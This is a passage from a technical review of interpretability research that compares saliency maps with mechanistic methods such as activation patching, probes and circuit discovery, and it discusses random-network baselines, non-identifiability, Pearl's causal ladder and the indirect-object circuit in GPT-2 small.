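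Casper's more basic complaint is that a saliency map only describes inputs someone has already looked at. He thinks an engineer could learn as much by going through a set of test images and noting what the network does with them. He knows of one exception, a 2022 study by Ziegler and colleagues in which scores for individual words helped people find inputs that fooled a language classifier. The method took a lot of human effort and only worked close to an existing example.

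Casper considers these troubles fairly typical of interpretability research, and *EIS XIII* (2024) makes a similar case against sparse autoencoders. In early May 2024 he published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next paper on them would achieve. When the paper came out later that month, he judged that it had met three, including the prediction that it would show the features could be useful for a practical kind of task. In his view it had not shown that they could find and remove a harmful behaviour as well as existing methods. He called the experiments brilliant but complained of hand-picked examples and missing comparisons. One reader replied that Anthropic had used features to steer the model's behaviour, which seemed practical enough. Casper answered that a fair test would fix a list of changes beforehand and then compare features with the other techniques people use to make them.

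A method can fail Casper's test even if it describes the network accurately, because knowing how a circuit works may not help with debugging. It can also pass without describing the network accurately, if it happens to steer the model well for reasons nobody understands. His posts are therefore more relevant to whether mechanistic work deserves its reputation than to whether it finds real mechanisms.

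### Doubt about the goal

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that there is a mechanism people could understand, so better validation would not satisfy them. They think large AI models are complex systems, like the weather and the mind, whose behaviour depends on countless weak interactions. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following each molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron.

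They also note that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind would take up less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If an explanation a billion times smaller than the model were possible, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far simpler model in the first place. A short explanation would also leave out the rare cases that follow no simple rule, which are often the dangerous ones.

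This is a strong argument against paragraph-length explanations of a whole model. It has less force against Olah's programme, since he expects no short answers. It also doesn't rule out explanations of single behaviours. Nanda and colleagues used a few lines of trigonometry to describe how their network adds, although that network did nothing else.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also list saliency maps and sparse autoencoders among past disappointments. They say that saliency maps barely changed when researchers randomized parts of the network, but this is too sweeping, because plain gradient and GradCAM maps did change. Their more telling example is from 2023, when DeepMind researchers spent months studying Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and found a group of components that seemed to carry out one task. When the researchers changed the task's format slightly, those components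 accounted for it less well. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite DeepMind's finding that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in what users write.

They instead recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or suppresses them. Hendrycks helped develop it, so he isn't a neutral judge of its rivals. Representation engineering itself intervenes on activations, so they object to explaining models from small parts upwards, not to causal experiments.

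Some researchers in the field have moved partway towards the critics' position. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda says his group stopped asking whether it was on track to decompose a model fully and started asking what each technique can do. The group found sparse autoencoders good at suggesting explanations for behaviour that nobody had anticipated, but simpler tools worked better when the group already knew which concept it wanted to detect or change.

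### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some looked significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a more serious form of the same problem.

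The paper opens with an experiment on BERT, a language model, with all its weights set at random. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence, and tested whether they correlated with the review being positive. They deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they found many individually significant correlations. At the usual 5% threshold, about 50 of every 1,000 tests on pure noise will come out significant. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off the activations, and it predicted sentiment better than chance.

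Correcting for multiple tests would remove the correlations, which the paper treats as the easy case. The probe's success is harder to dismiss. A random network still gives each word its own vector, and the average over a sentence keeps some trace of which words were in it. From this, a probe can learn that reviews containing "awful" tend to be negative without the network contributing anything.

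The paper separates four ways in which an interpretability result can fail:

- *Estimation error.* The result depends on the random seed, the data or the settings, or the researchers ran many tests and didn't correct for it.
- *Misspecification.* Even the best explanation of the permitted type fits the network badly.
- *Non-identifiability.* Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- *A mismatch between the measurement and the claim.* For example, a researcher shows that a probe can read a concept from the activations and reports that the network computes it.

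The random BERT result combines the first and the last of these. The paper proposes a test that catches much of both. The researcher applies the same method to $B$ copies of the network with random weights and records how well the explanation fits each time. If $k$ of the random copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}.$$

A trained network that beats all of 20 random copies gets a p-value of about 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. If it beats all of 100, the p-value is about 0.0099. The experiments used 100 random copies for each of three kinds of probe.

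| What the probe predicts | Model | Compared with random copies |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | No layer was significantly better, though later layers came closer |
| The part of speech of each word | BERT | Only the middle layers were significantly better, by much less than when compared with a simple guess |
| The latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia-160m | The trained model was clearly better by its final layers |

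In the sentiment test, every layer of the trained model easily beat random guessing, so a researcher who used only that comparison would have reported a finding. In the geography test, the model's initial word vectors already explained about 45% of the variation in location, and they still explained about 38% after passing through random layers. The paper warns against concluding that a layer lacks information because it fails the test, since the test measures how much training added beyond what the input already held.

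All three of the paper's experiments use probes, and none tests interventions. For causal methods, the paper cites earlier studies which found that circuit discovery and causal abstraction can also produce convincing explanations of random networks.

### When several explanations fit

Beating random networks is a low bar, and the paper considers non-identifiability the deeper problem. It defines an interpretability task by three things: a set of questions $q$ about the network, with weights $\mu$ that say how much each one counts; the permitted explanations $\mathcal{E}$; and a measure $D$ of how wrong an answer is. If $q(f)$ is the network's true answer and $S_e(q)$ the answer that explanation $e$ predicts, the error of the explanation is

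$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(f), S_e(q))\big].$$

The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in $\mathcal{E}$ has the smallest error, counting explanations as the same if they differ only in ways the researchers agreed to ignore. Otherwise, an accurate report would include every explanation tied for the smallest error.

The paper shows how a tie arises in a network with one input $X$, which is 0 or 1. Two components, $A$ and $B$, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A researcher tests each candidate circuit by setting everything outside it to zero. The circuit containing only $A$ reproduces the output perfectly, and so does the one containing only $B$. Preferring the smaller circuit doesn't break the tie, because the two are the same size and play identical roles. If she instead ablates one component at a time in the full network, neither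 ablation changes the output, and she might conclude that neither component matters.

She can break the tie by forcing one component to 1 while the input is 0:

| Test | Network | Circuit $A$ | Circuit $B$ | Circuit $A$ and $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 0, force $A$ to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 0, force $B$ to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both components is correct on every row. Forcing $A$ to 1 amounts to activation patching, since 1 is its value on the other input.

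The paper calls this situation *overdetermination*, meaning that a network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the behaviour. It mainly affects causal methods. The main problem for saliency maps, probes and sparse autoencoders is *underspecification*, meaning that many different explanations fit the same observations. Researchers can reduce underspecification by permitting fewer explanations, for example by limiting a probe's complexity. To reduce overdetermination, they need to ask more precise questions, usually by targeting their interventions better.

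### Does the distinction concede a difference in kind?

The distinction partly supports the defenders. With underspecification, the explanation a researcher picks may correspond to nothing in the network. By contrast, the researcher in the two-component example who reports only $A$ gives an incomplete account, but her claim about $A$ is correct because $A$ is sufficient. She can find the rest by running more experiments of the kind she already uses.

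But the line the paper draws doesn't separate mechanistic interpretability from saliency. It puts sparse autoencoders on the same side as saliency maps, although they supply the units for much mechanistic work. Some saliency methods intervene by covering parts of an image, and overdetermination can mislead them too. If a photograph shows two dogs, covering either one may leave the score for "dog" almost unchanged, and the map will make both look unimportant. So the paper concedes at most a difference between methods that intervene and methods that only predict, and both mechanistic interpretability and saliency include methods of each kind.

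The paper's formal framework makes even that difference look more like one of degree, because it describes every method by the same three choices. Probing and circuit discovery use different kinds of questions. Adding questions can rule out explanations that previously fit perfectly, but it can never restore one already ruled out. On this view, interventions are better because they allow more and sharper questions, but a particular set of interventions may still be too limited to decide between explanations.

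### The defenders' reply

Defenders of causal interventions can accept that both families of methods need validation and still deny that they are equally hard to validate. When a researcher patches an attention head and records how the output changes, that effect has a single correct value. *The Dead Salmons* agrees, and places the uncertainty in the further claim that the mechanism is located in that head. Saliency methods can fail earlier, since Bilodeau and colleagues proved that integrated gradients and SHAP may not even reveal whether the output rises or falls with a feature.

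*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests judging a saliency method by how well its scores match the actual effects of interventions. Interventions can therefore be used to correct saliency maps, but not the reverse. A mechanistic explanation also makes claims about intermediate steps, which gives critics more places to look for an error.

Tests of this sort are also easy to run. The paper notes that a researcher can scramble the activations at one layer with no more compute than a single run of the model, and that she has complete access to the network, which no neuroscientist has to a brain. But saliency methods have the same advantages. Adebayo and colleagues could randomize classifiers just as easily, yet saliency maps were in use for years before anyone did. Easy validation therefore counts in favour of mechanistic work only to the extent that researchers carry it out.

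Defenders also point to results. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, writes that success stories are increasing fast even as the field's researchers meet scepticism and dismissal. Whether a success story counters the parity argument depends on what the researchers compared it with. *The Dead Salmons* cautions that a practical benchmark can also reward an empty explanation if nobody runs it on a random network or reports the uncertainty.

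The reply is weakest for large models. In the two-component network, the researchers knew where both pathways were, so they knew which interventions would separate them. In a larger network, a backup pathway may operate only on some inputs, and the paper calls finding interventions that would expose it an open problem.

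## The case that the difference lies in the claim, not in the method

Both defenders and sceptics of causal interventions usually treat them as a separate family of methods from saliency maps. On a third view, the two families share much of their mathematics, and the errors arise when a researcher claims more than her calculation can support.

### One formula, two places in the network

When Zeiler and Fergus covered part of a photograph, they were intervening on the input. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) gives the score of a covered patch $p$ as

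$$f(x) - f(x|_{p=0}),$$

the output on the whole image minus the output with the patch set to zero. If $p$ is an attention head instead of a patch of pixels, this is the formula for zero ablation. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write the effect of any component $z$ inside a network in nearly the same way:

$$\text{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \text{do}(z = z_2)).$$

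Here $m$ is some measure of the output, such as the probability of the right next word, $z_1$ is the value of $z$ on the input $x$, and $\text{do}(z = z_2)$ means that the researcher sets $z$ to $z_2$. They add that much early work intervened on inputs and that researchers now mostly intervene on components.

Methods have also moved in the other direction, from saliency into the study of circuits. Exact activation patching needs a separate run of the network for every activation a researcher wants to test. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has 1,200 attention heads, so testing each head at each position of a 100-token text takes 120,000 runs. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes a shortcut that he worked on at Anthropic with Olah and others. Let $a$ be a component's activation on the prompt under study, $a'$ its activation on a contrasting prompt, and $M(a)$ the output measure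 as a function of that activation. The exact effect of the patch is

$$\Delta = M(a') - M(a).$$

If the change is small, $M$ stays close to its tangent at $a$:

$$M(a') \approx M(a) + (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta \approx (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}.$$

One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the gradient for every component at once. Two ordinary runs to collect $a$ and $a'$, plus that backward pass, are therefore enough to estimate the effect of every possible patch. Nanda calls this method *attribution patching* and estimates that it reduces the computation in the GPT-2 XL example by a factor of about 30,000.

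Now apply the same formula to the input itself and insert zero, so that $a = x$ and $a' = 0$:

$$(0 - x)\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = -\,x\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}.$$

This is gradient times input, one of the saliency methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested, with the sign reversed. The sign differs because patching measures how the replacement changes the output, while a saliency map scores the input by how much its removal would reduce the output.

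Researchers have also adapted integrated gradients to study a network's internals. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses a method by Hanna and colleagues that scores each connection between two components. The method averages gradients at several points between two prompts' inputs, much as integrated gradients does between a baseline and an image.

Attribution patching also inherits the weakness of gradients. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that its estimates correlate fairly weakly with exact patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and are about twice as large. Nanda found the approximation decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as the running total to which every layer adds its output. The errors may be concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*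 (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2, which suggests patching those exactly and estimating the rest.

Nanda recommends using the method to find candidates and then checking them with real patches. He worries more about important components that score near zero than about unimportant ones that score high, because nobody goes back to check a component that seemed unimportant.

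### Two functions that flatten out

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the function $y = \min(1, x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. A network can compute it with a single ReLU as $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. At $x = 2$, attribution patching, like gradient times input, misses the whole effect of setting $x$ to 0, because the gradient there is zero. Adding higher-order terms doesn't help, because the higher derivatives are zero too. The second-order correction in *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) assumes a smooth function, and this one isn't smooth because it has a corner at $x = 1$.

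The gradient can also overstate an effect. At $x = 0.5$ the gradient is 1, so the estimated effect of raising $x$ to 2 is 1.5, three times the real effect of 0.5. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* found a similar curve in one connection whose effect the estimate overstated, with the output changing less and less as the activation moved towards its patched value.

The intervention gives the right answer in this example and the gradient doesn't, which is the usual argument for a difference in kind. But with two inputs, ablating one at a time can fail in the same way as the gradient. Take $y = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at the point $(1, 1)$, where the output is 1. Both gradients are 0 because $x_1 + x_2 = 2$ is past the bend at 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which introduced the saliency method DeepLIFT, uses a network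 that saturates in this way to criticise gradients. Removing either input alone also changes nothing, since $\min(1, 0 + 1) = 1$, as with the two redundant components in *The Dead Salmons*. Setting both inputs to 0 lowers the output to 0, so the gradient and the single ablation both miss the inputs' joint effect.

Integrated gradients does find something. Along the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ the function equals $\min(1, 2\alpha)$, so each gradient is 1 until $\alpha = \tfrac12$ and 0 afterwards:

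$$E_{\text{IG}}(x)_i = (1 - 0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha = \tfrac12 .$$

The scores add up to 1, as completeness requires. But they don't tell a reader that either input would have been enough. Two other functions with the same output at $(1,1)$ and at $(0,0)$ receive the same scores:

| At $(1,1)$ | $\min(1, x_1+x_2)$: either input is enough | $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)$: each adds half | $\max(0, x_1+x_2-1)$: both are needed |
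|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient for each input | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Drop when one input goes to 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Drop when both go to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients for each input | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The gradient and the single ablation agree in every column and distinguish the three functions. Integrated gradients and the joint ablation don't distinguish them. To learn that either input is enough, a researcher has to combine the single ablation with the joint one. The same arithmetic applies if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two attention heads.

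Nanda concedes that attribution patching is badly suited to this situation because it estimates each patch's effect with everything else held fixed. He counts tracking interactions as a key advantage of patching several components together, but someone has to choose which components. GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads form 719,400 pairs, and testing every pair would still miss redundancy among three heads.

There also isn't always one right way to divide an effect among inputs. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of zero, Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients gives the whole score to $x_1$, while the method behind SHAP gives each input half. They call a preference between these results somewhat subjective. Ablation gives each input the whole score, because setting either one to zero reduces the output to zero. The scores differ because the methods measure different things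 about the function.

### Pearl's three rungs

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers state their question before picking a method. They use two terms from statistics, *estimand* for the quantity that would answer the question if computed exactly, and *estimator* for a procedure that approximates it. Activation patching and attribution patching have the same estimand but different estimators. The gradient and the effect of an ablation are different estimands, but they coincide when the function is a straight line.

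They then sort the questions using the causal ladder, a scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has three rungs, and evidence on one rung doesn't justify claims on the next. Let $h$ be some activations and $y$ the output.

- *Association*: does $y$ vary with $h$? Here $p(y \mid h)$ differs from $p(y)$, and watching the network is enough to find out.
- *Intervention*: does $y$ change when someone sets $h$? The quantity is $p(y \mid \text{do}(h := \tilde h))$, usually averaged over a set of prompts.
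- *Counterfactual*: on one particular input $x_0$ that has already produced an output, what would the output have been with $\tilde h$ in place of $h$? The quantity is $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde h}(x_0)$.

Their example for the lowest rung is a probe that predicts the sentiment of new texts from a model's twelfth layer with 92% accuracy. This justifies the claim that sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12, but not the claim that the model represents sentiment there, since the activations may contain information that the model never uses. In a real case, a probe predicts parts of speech from BERT's activations with more than 97% accuracy. When Elazar and colleagues removed the information that such probes rely on, BERT's ability to predict words barely declined.

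To make a second-rung claim in the sentiment example, a researcher would replace the part of layer 12 that the probe reads with its value from a negative review and see whether the model's continuation turns negative. If it does, she can claim that changing this part of the activations changes the tone on the prompts she tested. She can't claim to have found *the* sentiment mechanism, because other parts of the network may have the same effect. For a third-rung claim, she would take a single review that the model gave a friendly summary and ask whether that summary would have been hostile if that part of layer 12 had held its value from the negative review.

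Joshi and colleagues think researchers seldom reach the third rung of Pearl's causal ladder, counterfactuals. Pearl's procedure for these first infers the hidden circumstances of the case from what happened, then makes the change, and finally predicts the result with those circumstances held fixed. They say standard patching carries out only the middle step, making the change.

This is less convincing for a neural network than for a patient or an economy. The hidden circumstances of a network's run are its weights, its input and any random choices among possible next words, and a researcher can hold all of these fixed. Mueller and colleagues themselves treat the network's computation graph as a complete causal graph. Rerunning the same prompt with one activation changed then seems to answer the counterfactual question directly, at least when the question is about the activation and not about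 a concept it supposedly represents. Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide. It is harder to generalize from one prompt to others, or to show that a vector represents a concept such as "sentiment".

They are also inconsistent about saliency. They put all feature attribution on the lowest rung because it doesn't intervene on the data-generating process, yet in their own table of questions they put changes to the prompt on the second rung, alongside activation patching. Covering part of an image also changes the input, so it belongs on the second rung too. If the data-generating process means the world that produced the data, activation patching doesn't intervene on it either.

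### Claims that outrun the evidence

The ladder is more useful for comparing a paper's wording with its experiments. Joshi and colleagues list common mismatches, most of them from mechanistic work, and propose ways to close the gaps:

| What the researcher found | What she claims | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts a concept from the activations | The model computes with the concept | Change the direction in question and measure the behaviour |
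| An input part has a high score on one input | That part matters to the model in general | Average the effect of removing it over many inputs, and vary the baseline |
| Patching a set of components changes the behaviour | This is the circuit for the behaviour | Rule out other sets that would do the same |
| A set of components is sufficient | The set is necessary | Remove it and check whether the behaviour goes |
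| One direction predicts a concept best | The concept lies along that direction | Test whether the concept takes up several dimensions |
| A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations well | Its features are the network's own | Show that the data and the method allow only one solution |

To separate sufficiency from necessity, proponents of this view rely on *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), which advises patching in both directions. A researcher can insert an activation from the normal prompt into a run on an altered prompt to test whether it restores the right answer, and insert an activation from the altered prompt into the normal run to test whether it breaks the answer. In the example $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, restoring $x_1$ alone in a run where both inputs are 0 brings back the full output, while removing $x_1$ alone from the normal run changes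 nothing. It takes both experiments to show that $x_1$ is sufficient but not necessary.

Joshi and colleagues checked how common such mismatches are in 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They rated the rung of each method and the rung that the wording suggests. They counted "correlates with" as association, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 53.5% used wording from a higher rung than the method. The gap was one rung in 76 cases and two in 23. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate of mismatches, 0.64, although most of their experiments are already on the second rung.

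The study is a pilot, and language models did most of the rating. Seven models agreed only moderately on the size of the gaps (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). When the researchers checked 43 of the claims against the original papers, 84% needed no correction. The rate also depends on how ordinary phrases are read, since an author who writes "the circuit" may mean only the one she found. Leaving out gaps that rest on such phrases alone lowers the rate to 47%. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured wording, not whether the experiments are sound. Still, using a causal method clearly didn't keep authors from overstating their claims.

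### From relevance to role

Even a carefully worded claim about an intervention can leave out what most people want from a mechanism. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a component's *causal relevance*, meaning that changing it changes the behaviour, from its *causal role*, the operation it performs. One measured effect is often compatible with several roles.

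Nanda points out a good example in his own write-up. In one sentence, John and Mary go to a store and John gives a bag to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". In a second version, Mary gives the bag and the answer is "John". Nanda patched GPT-2 Small's activations from the first version into the second at each layer and word position. In the early layers, the patch that flipped the answer was at the giver's name. Around layers 7 and 8 it shifted to the last word, so information about the giver moves to the end of the sentence around those layers.

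The experiment doesn't show what the network does with the information. The network may detect early on that one name occurs twice and pass that fact along, or it may send the giver's name to the last position and copy any earlier name that differs from it. Nanda calls the second account equally valid on this evidence. The experiment also can't show how the network determines that a name should come next, because a name should come next in both versions and everything they share cancels out.

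Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation first, then looking for an intervention for which rival explanations imply different results. In this case, a researcher could take the patch from a sentence about Alice and Bob in which Alice gives the bag. If the patch carries the name "Alice", it should favour neither John nor Mary. If it carries the fact that the first-mentioned person came up twice, it should push the answer towards Mary, the second person mentioned.

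They borrow many of their examples from neuroscience, where researchers met the same difficulty earlier. When Li and colleagues studied mice preparing a movement, they found the relevant activity in both hemispheres of the brain. Each hemisphere might have maintained its own activity, each might have depended on the other, or the two might have backed each other up. Briefly silencing one hemisphere disturbed the activity, but it quickly recovered. After the researchers silenced both, it had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Hu and colleagues conclude that either hemisphere can maintain the activity and that the connection between them lets one restore the other. As with $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, finding this out took both the single and the joint intervention.

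Permanent damage and temporary silencing can also have different effects. In zebra finches, silencing one brain region immediately disrupts singing, but birds with permanent damage there recover their song. Language models, too, can partly compensate for an ablation. So the size of an effect depends on how the rest of the system reacts as well as on the component itself.

### Explanations judged by use

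Some researchers would judge an explanation by what people can do with it, regardless of its rung. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Nanda's group at Google DeepMind, takes this view. The group no longer aims to reverse engineer whole models and measures its progress on *proxy tasks*, which are measurable tasks chosen because success on them should bring researchers closer to the real goal. By this standard, a saliency map, a circuit and a plain probe can all be compared on the same task, and it matters little whether they are different kinds of explanation. Casper similarly demands that a method help engineers more than the alternatives do.

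Joshi and colleagues trace this view to the philosophers William James and John Dewey, for whom two theories that lead to the same predictions and interventions are equivalent for practical purposes. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) apply a related idea to neural networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They doubt that a network has one true set of parts, much as biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without claiming that any one level is the real one. A researcher who wants to control outputs may need to divide a network into different parts than one who wants to detect deception.

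Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task matters only if it carries over to the real goal, which requires the method to have picked up something that holds beyond the proxy. They cite a study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which probes built on sparse autoencoder features failed when the data changed. They think a researcher who had asked which explanations her training data could rule out would have expected this. Pragmatists can answer that a test on new data, the kind of test they recommend, exposed the problem. Joshi and colleagues agree that such testing helps and admit that nobody has yet checked whether their framework predicts failures in advance.

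The pragmatic view is weakest where no realistic proxy exists. If researchers worry that a model will deceive people in a situation that has never come up, they can't measure success in that situation and have to argue from how the model works. Another objection concerns basic research. A reader commented on the pragmatists' post that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said beforehand what their theories would be good for.

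### What only the inside can show

Defenders of causal methods can accept much of this and still insist on one real difference. Some claims are about how a network computes its output, and no experiment on its inputs can settle them. A small example makes the point exactly. With $s = x_1 + x_2$, two networks can compute the function $\min(1, s)$ in different ways:

$$P:\; y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - s), \qquad\qquad Q:\; y = s - \text{ReLU}(s - 1).$$

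$P$ and $Q$ give the same output on every possible input, so no experiment on the inputs can tell them apart. Input gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP scores and all input ablations, single or joint, are the same for both. But each network has one hidden neuron, whose activation at $(1,1)$ is 0 in $P$ and 1 in $Q$. Setting that neuron to zero distinguishes the networks, because it leaves $P$'s output at 1 and raises $Q$'s from 1 to 2.

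Sundararajan and colleagues would not count this against saliency maps. They require that two networks with the same outputs on all inputs receive the same scores, a property they call *implementation invariance*. Training can produce different weights that compute the same function, and they see no reason why credit for the output should depend on that difference. They consider it a flaw that DeepLIFT breaks this rule. The rule is reasonable for deciding which parts of the input deserve credit, but it removes the information needed to understand how the network works.

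The example supports a distinction between examining a network's inputs and examining its internals, but not one between gradients and interventions. Attribution patching, a gradient method, gives the right answer for both networks at $(1,1)$ when applied to the hidden neuron, so it does better here than any intervention on the inputs. In $Q$ the gradient of the output with respect to the neuron is $-1$, so the estimated effect of setting the neuron to zero is $(0 - 1)\times(-1) = 1$. In $P$ the neuron is already at zero, so the estimate is 0.

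Unlike $P$ and $Q$, trained networks that solve a task in different ways will rarely agree on every input. Williams and colleagues therefore want researchers to use behaviour as evidence about mechanisms, by mapping odd cases and looking for errors typical of a particular algorithm. They think researchers have neglected such evidence because they describe their field as the study of a network's inner workings.

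### When the units are wrong

Sceptics have a different complaint about the ladder. It ranks experiments on a given $h$, but someone has to decide what $h$ is, and a sound intervention on badly chosen units yields a false description. Suppose a network holds two numbers about a review. The first, $u$, is $1$ if the review is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. The second, $v$, is $1$ for films and $-1$ for restaurants. The network's verdict depends only on $u$. A researcher's method, however, splits the activations into

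$$p = \tfrac12(u + v), \qquad q = \tfrac12(u - v).$$

Since $u = p + q$ and $v = p - q$, the units $p$ and $q$ preserve all the information in $u$ and $v$. Suppose that in her data every positive review is about a film and every negative one is about a restaurant. Then $u = v$, so $p$ equals the sentiment and $q$ is always zero. Removing $p$ erases the verdict and patching $p$ reverses it, so she labels $p$ "sentiment". A method that favours few active units, as sparse autoencoders do, would even yield $p$ and $q$ rather than the true pair, because only one of them is ever active. But in a positive restaurant review, $u = 1$ and $v = -1$, so $p = 0$ and removing it has no effect.

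Every experiment she ran was on the second rung, and running more of them on the same data would have confirmed the mistake. Joshi and colleagues anticipate this problem and discuss the same pair, sentiment and topic. They compare it to having two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. You can't tell which is which by looking at them or weighing them, but you can with a magnet. For the reviews, the magnet would be data in which the sentiment changes while the topic stays the same. Researchers can collect such data when they already suspect that topic is being confused with sentiment, but a large model may mix concepts in ways that nobody has thought of.

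Hu and colleagues would have her treat $p$ as a hypothesis from the start and check whether another way of dividing up the activations explains the behaviour better. They cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex, where scientists left out every neuron that individually responded to task information and could still read that information from the combined activity of the rest. A search for single selective neurons would have missed it. Williams and colleagues don't believe in one true set of units, but they can still rank the candidates by how well each supports prediction and intervention. By that standard $u$ is better than $p$ for anyone whose reviews include a restaurant that people liked.

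## Whether mechanistic explanations are global or local

The researcher who labelled $p$ "sentiment" ran sound interventions, but on too narrow a range of inputs. Whether a researcher intervenes is a separate question from how many inputs her claim covers. People arguing about saliency often confuse the two, because defenders of circuits tend to compare a causal account of a whole behaviour with a correlational picture of one input.

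### Two distinctions, four kinds of method

An explanation is *local* if it concerns one input and *global* if it concerns a whole class of inputs. It is *observational* if the researcher only records what the network computes, including its gradients, and *interventional* if she changes something. Methods exist for all four combinations:

| | One input | A class of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | A gradient map of one photograph | Absolute SHAP scores averaged over a dataset; a probe that predicts sentiment across many texts |
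| Interventional | Covering parts of one photograph; patching one prompt | Ablating a head on thousands of prompts; replacing the adding network's neurons with formulas on every pair of numbers |

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats saliency and mechanistic interpretability as separate families, but both include methods in more than one of these cells.

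Averaging saliency scores gives a sensible global summary when each part of the input has a fixed meaning, as in a table of patients whose third column is always age. Averaging heat maps of photographs mostly gives a blur, because a dog can appear anywhere in the frame. Important words also change position from text to text, so circuit researchers write prompts from templates that put those words at known positions. Some circuits even start out as averaged gradients. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) used Hanna and colleagues' method to score connections for one task over 13,000 prompts.

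Global claims also come in different strengths. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the effect of ablating some head on input $x$. A researcher can report

$$\Delta(x_0), \qquad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\Delta(x)], \qquad\text{or}\qquad \Delta(x)\ \text{for every}\ x \in D,$$

that is, the effect on one prompt, the average over a set of prompts $D$, or the effect on each member of $D$. A head that raises the right answer's score by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half has an average effect of zero, although it matters on all of them. Most global claims about circuits concern averages, over a set $D$ that the researcher chose.

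### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known attempt at a global account of a language model's behaviour is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies *indirect object identification* (IOI) in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In this task, the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The subject's name (John) appears twice, and the right continuation is the indirect object's name (Mary), which appears once. The paper generates its sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. It measures performance by the *logit difference*, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

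They worked backwards from the output. For each head they inserted the activation from a similar sentence with three unrelated names, but let the change travel only along a chosen route, for example straight to the output without passing through other heads. This is *path patching*. A few late heads had large effects. Wang and colleagues then looked for the earlier heads that influenced those, and continued back towards the names. They ended with 26 heads in seven groups:

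| Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first one and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first one and pass on the same information |
| S-inhibition heads | At the final word, use that information to steer the name movers away from "John" |
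| Name movers | At the final word, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Copy the name when researchers ablate the ordinary name movers |

Wang and colleagues summarise this as a three-step algorithm: find the names, remove any that repeats, and output the one that is left. To test the circuit, they replaced the activation of every head outside it with that head's average over the three-name sentences. The circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's, so they report that it achieves 87% of the model's performance. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the model differently. Removing the worst set they found left a gap of 3.09 between the two, nearly as large as the original logit difference, so the circuit omits components that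 the model can use.

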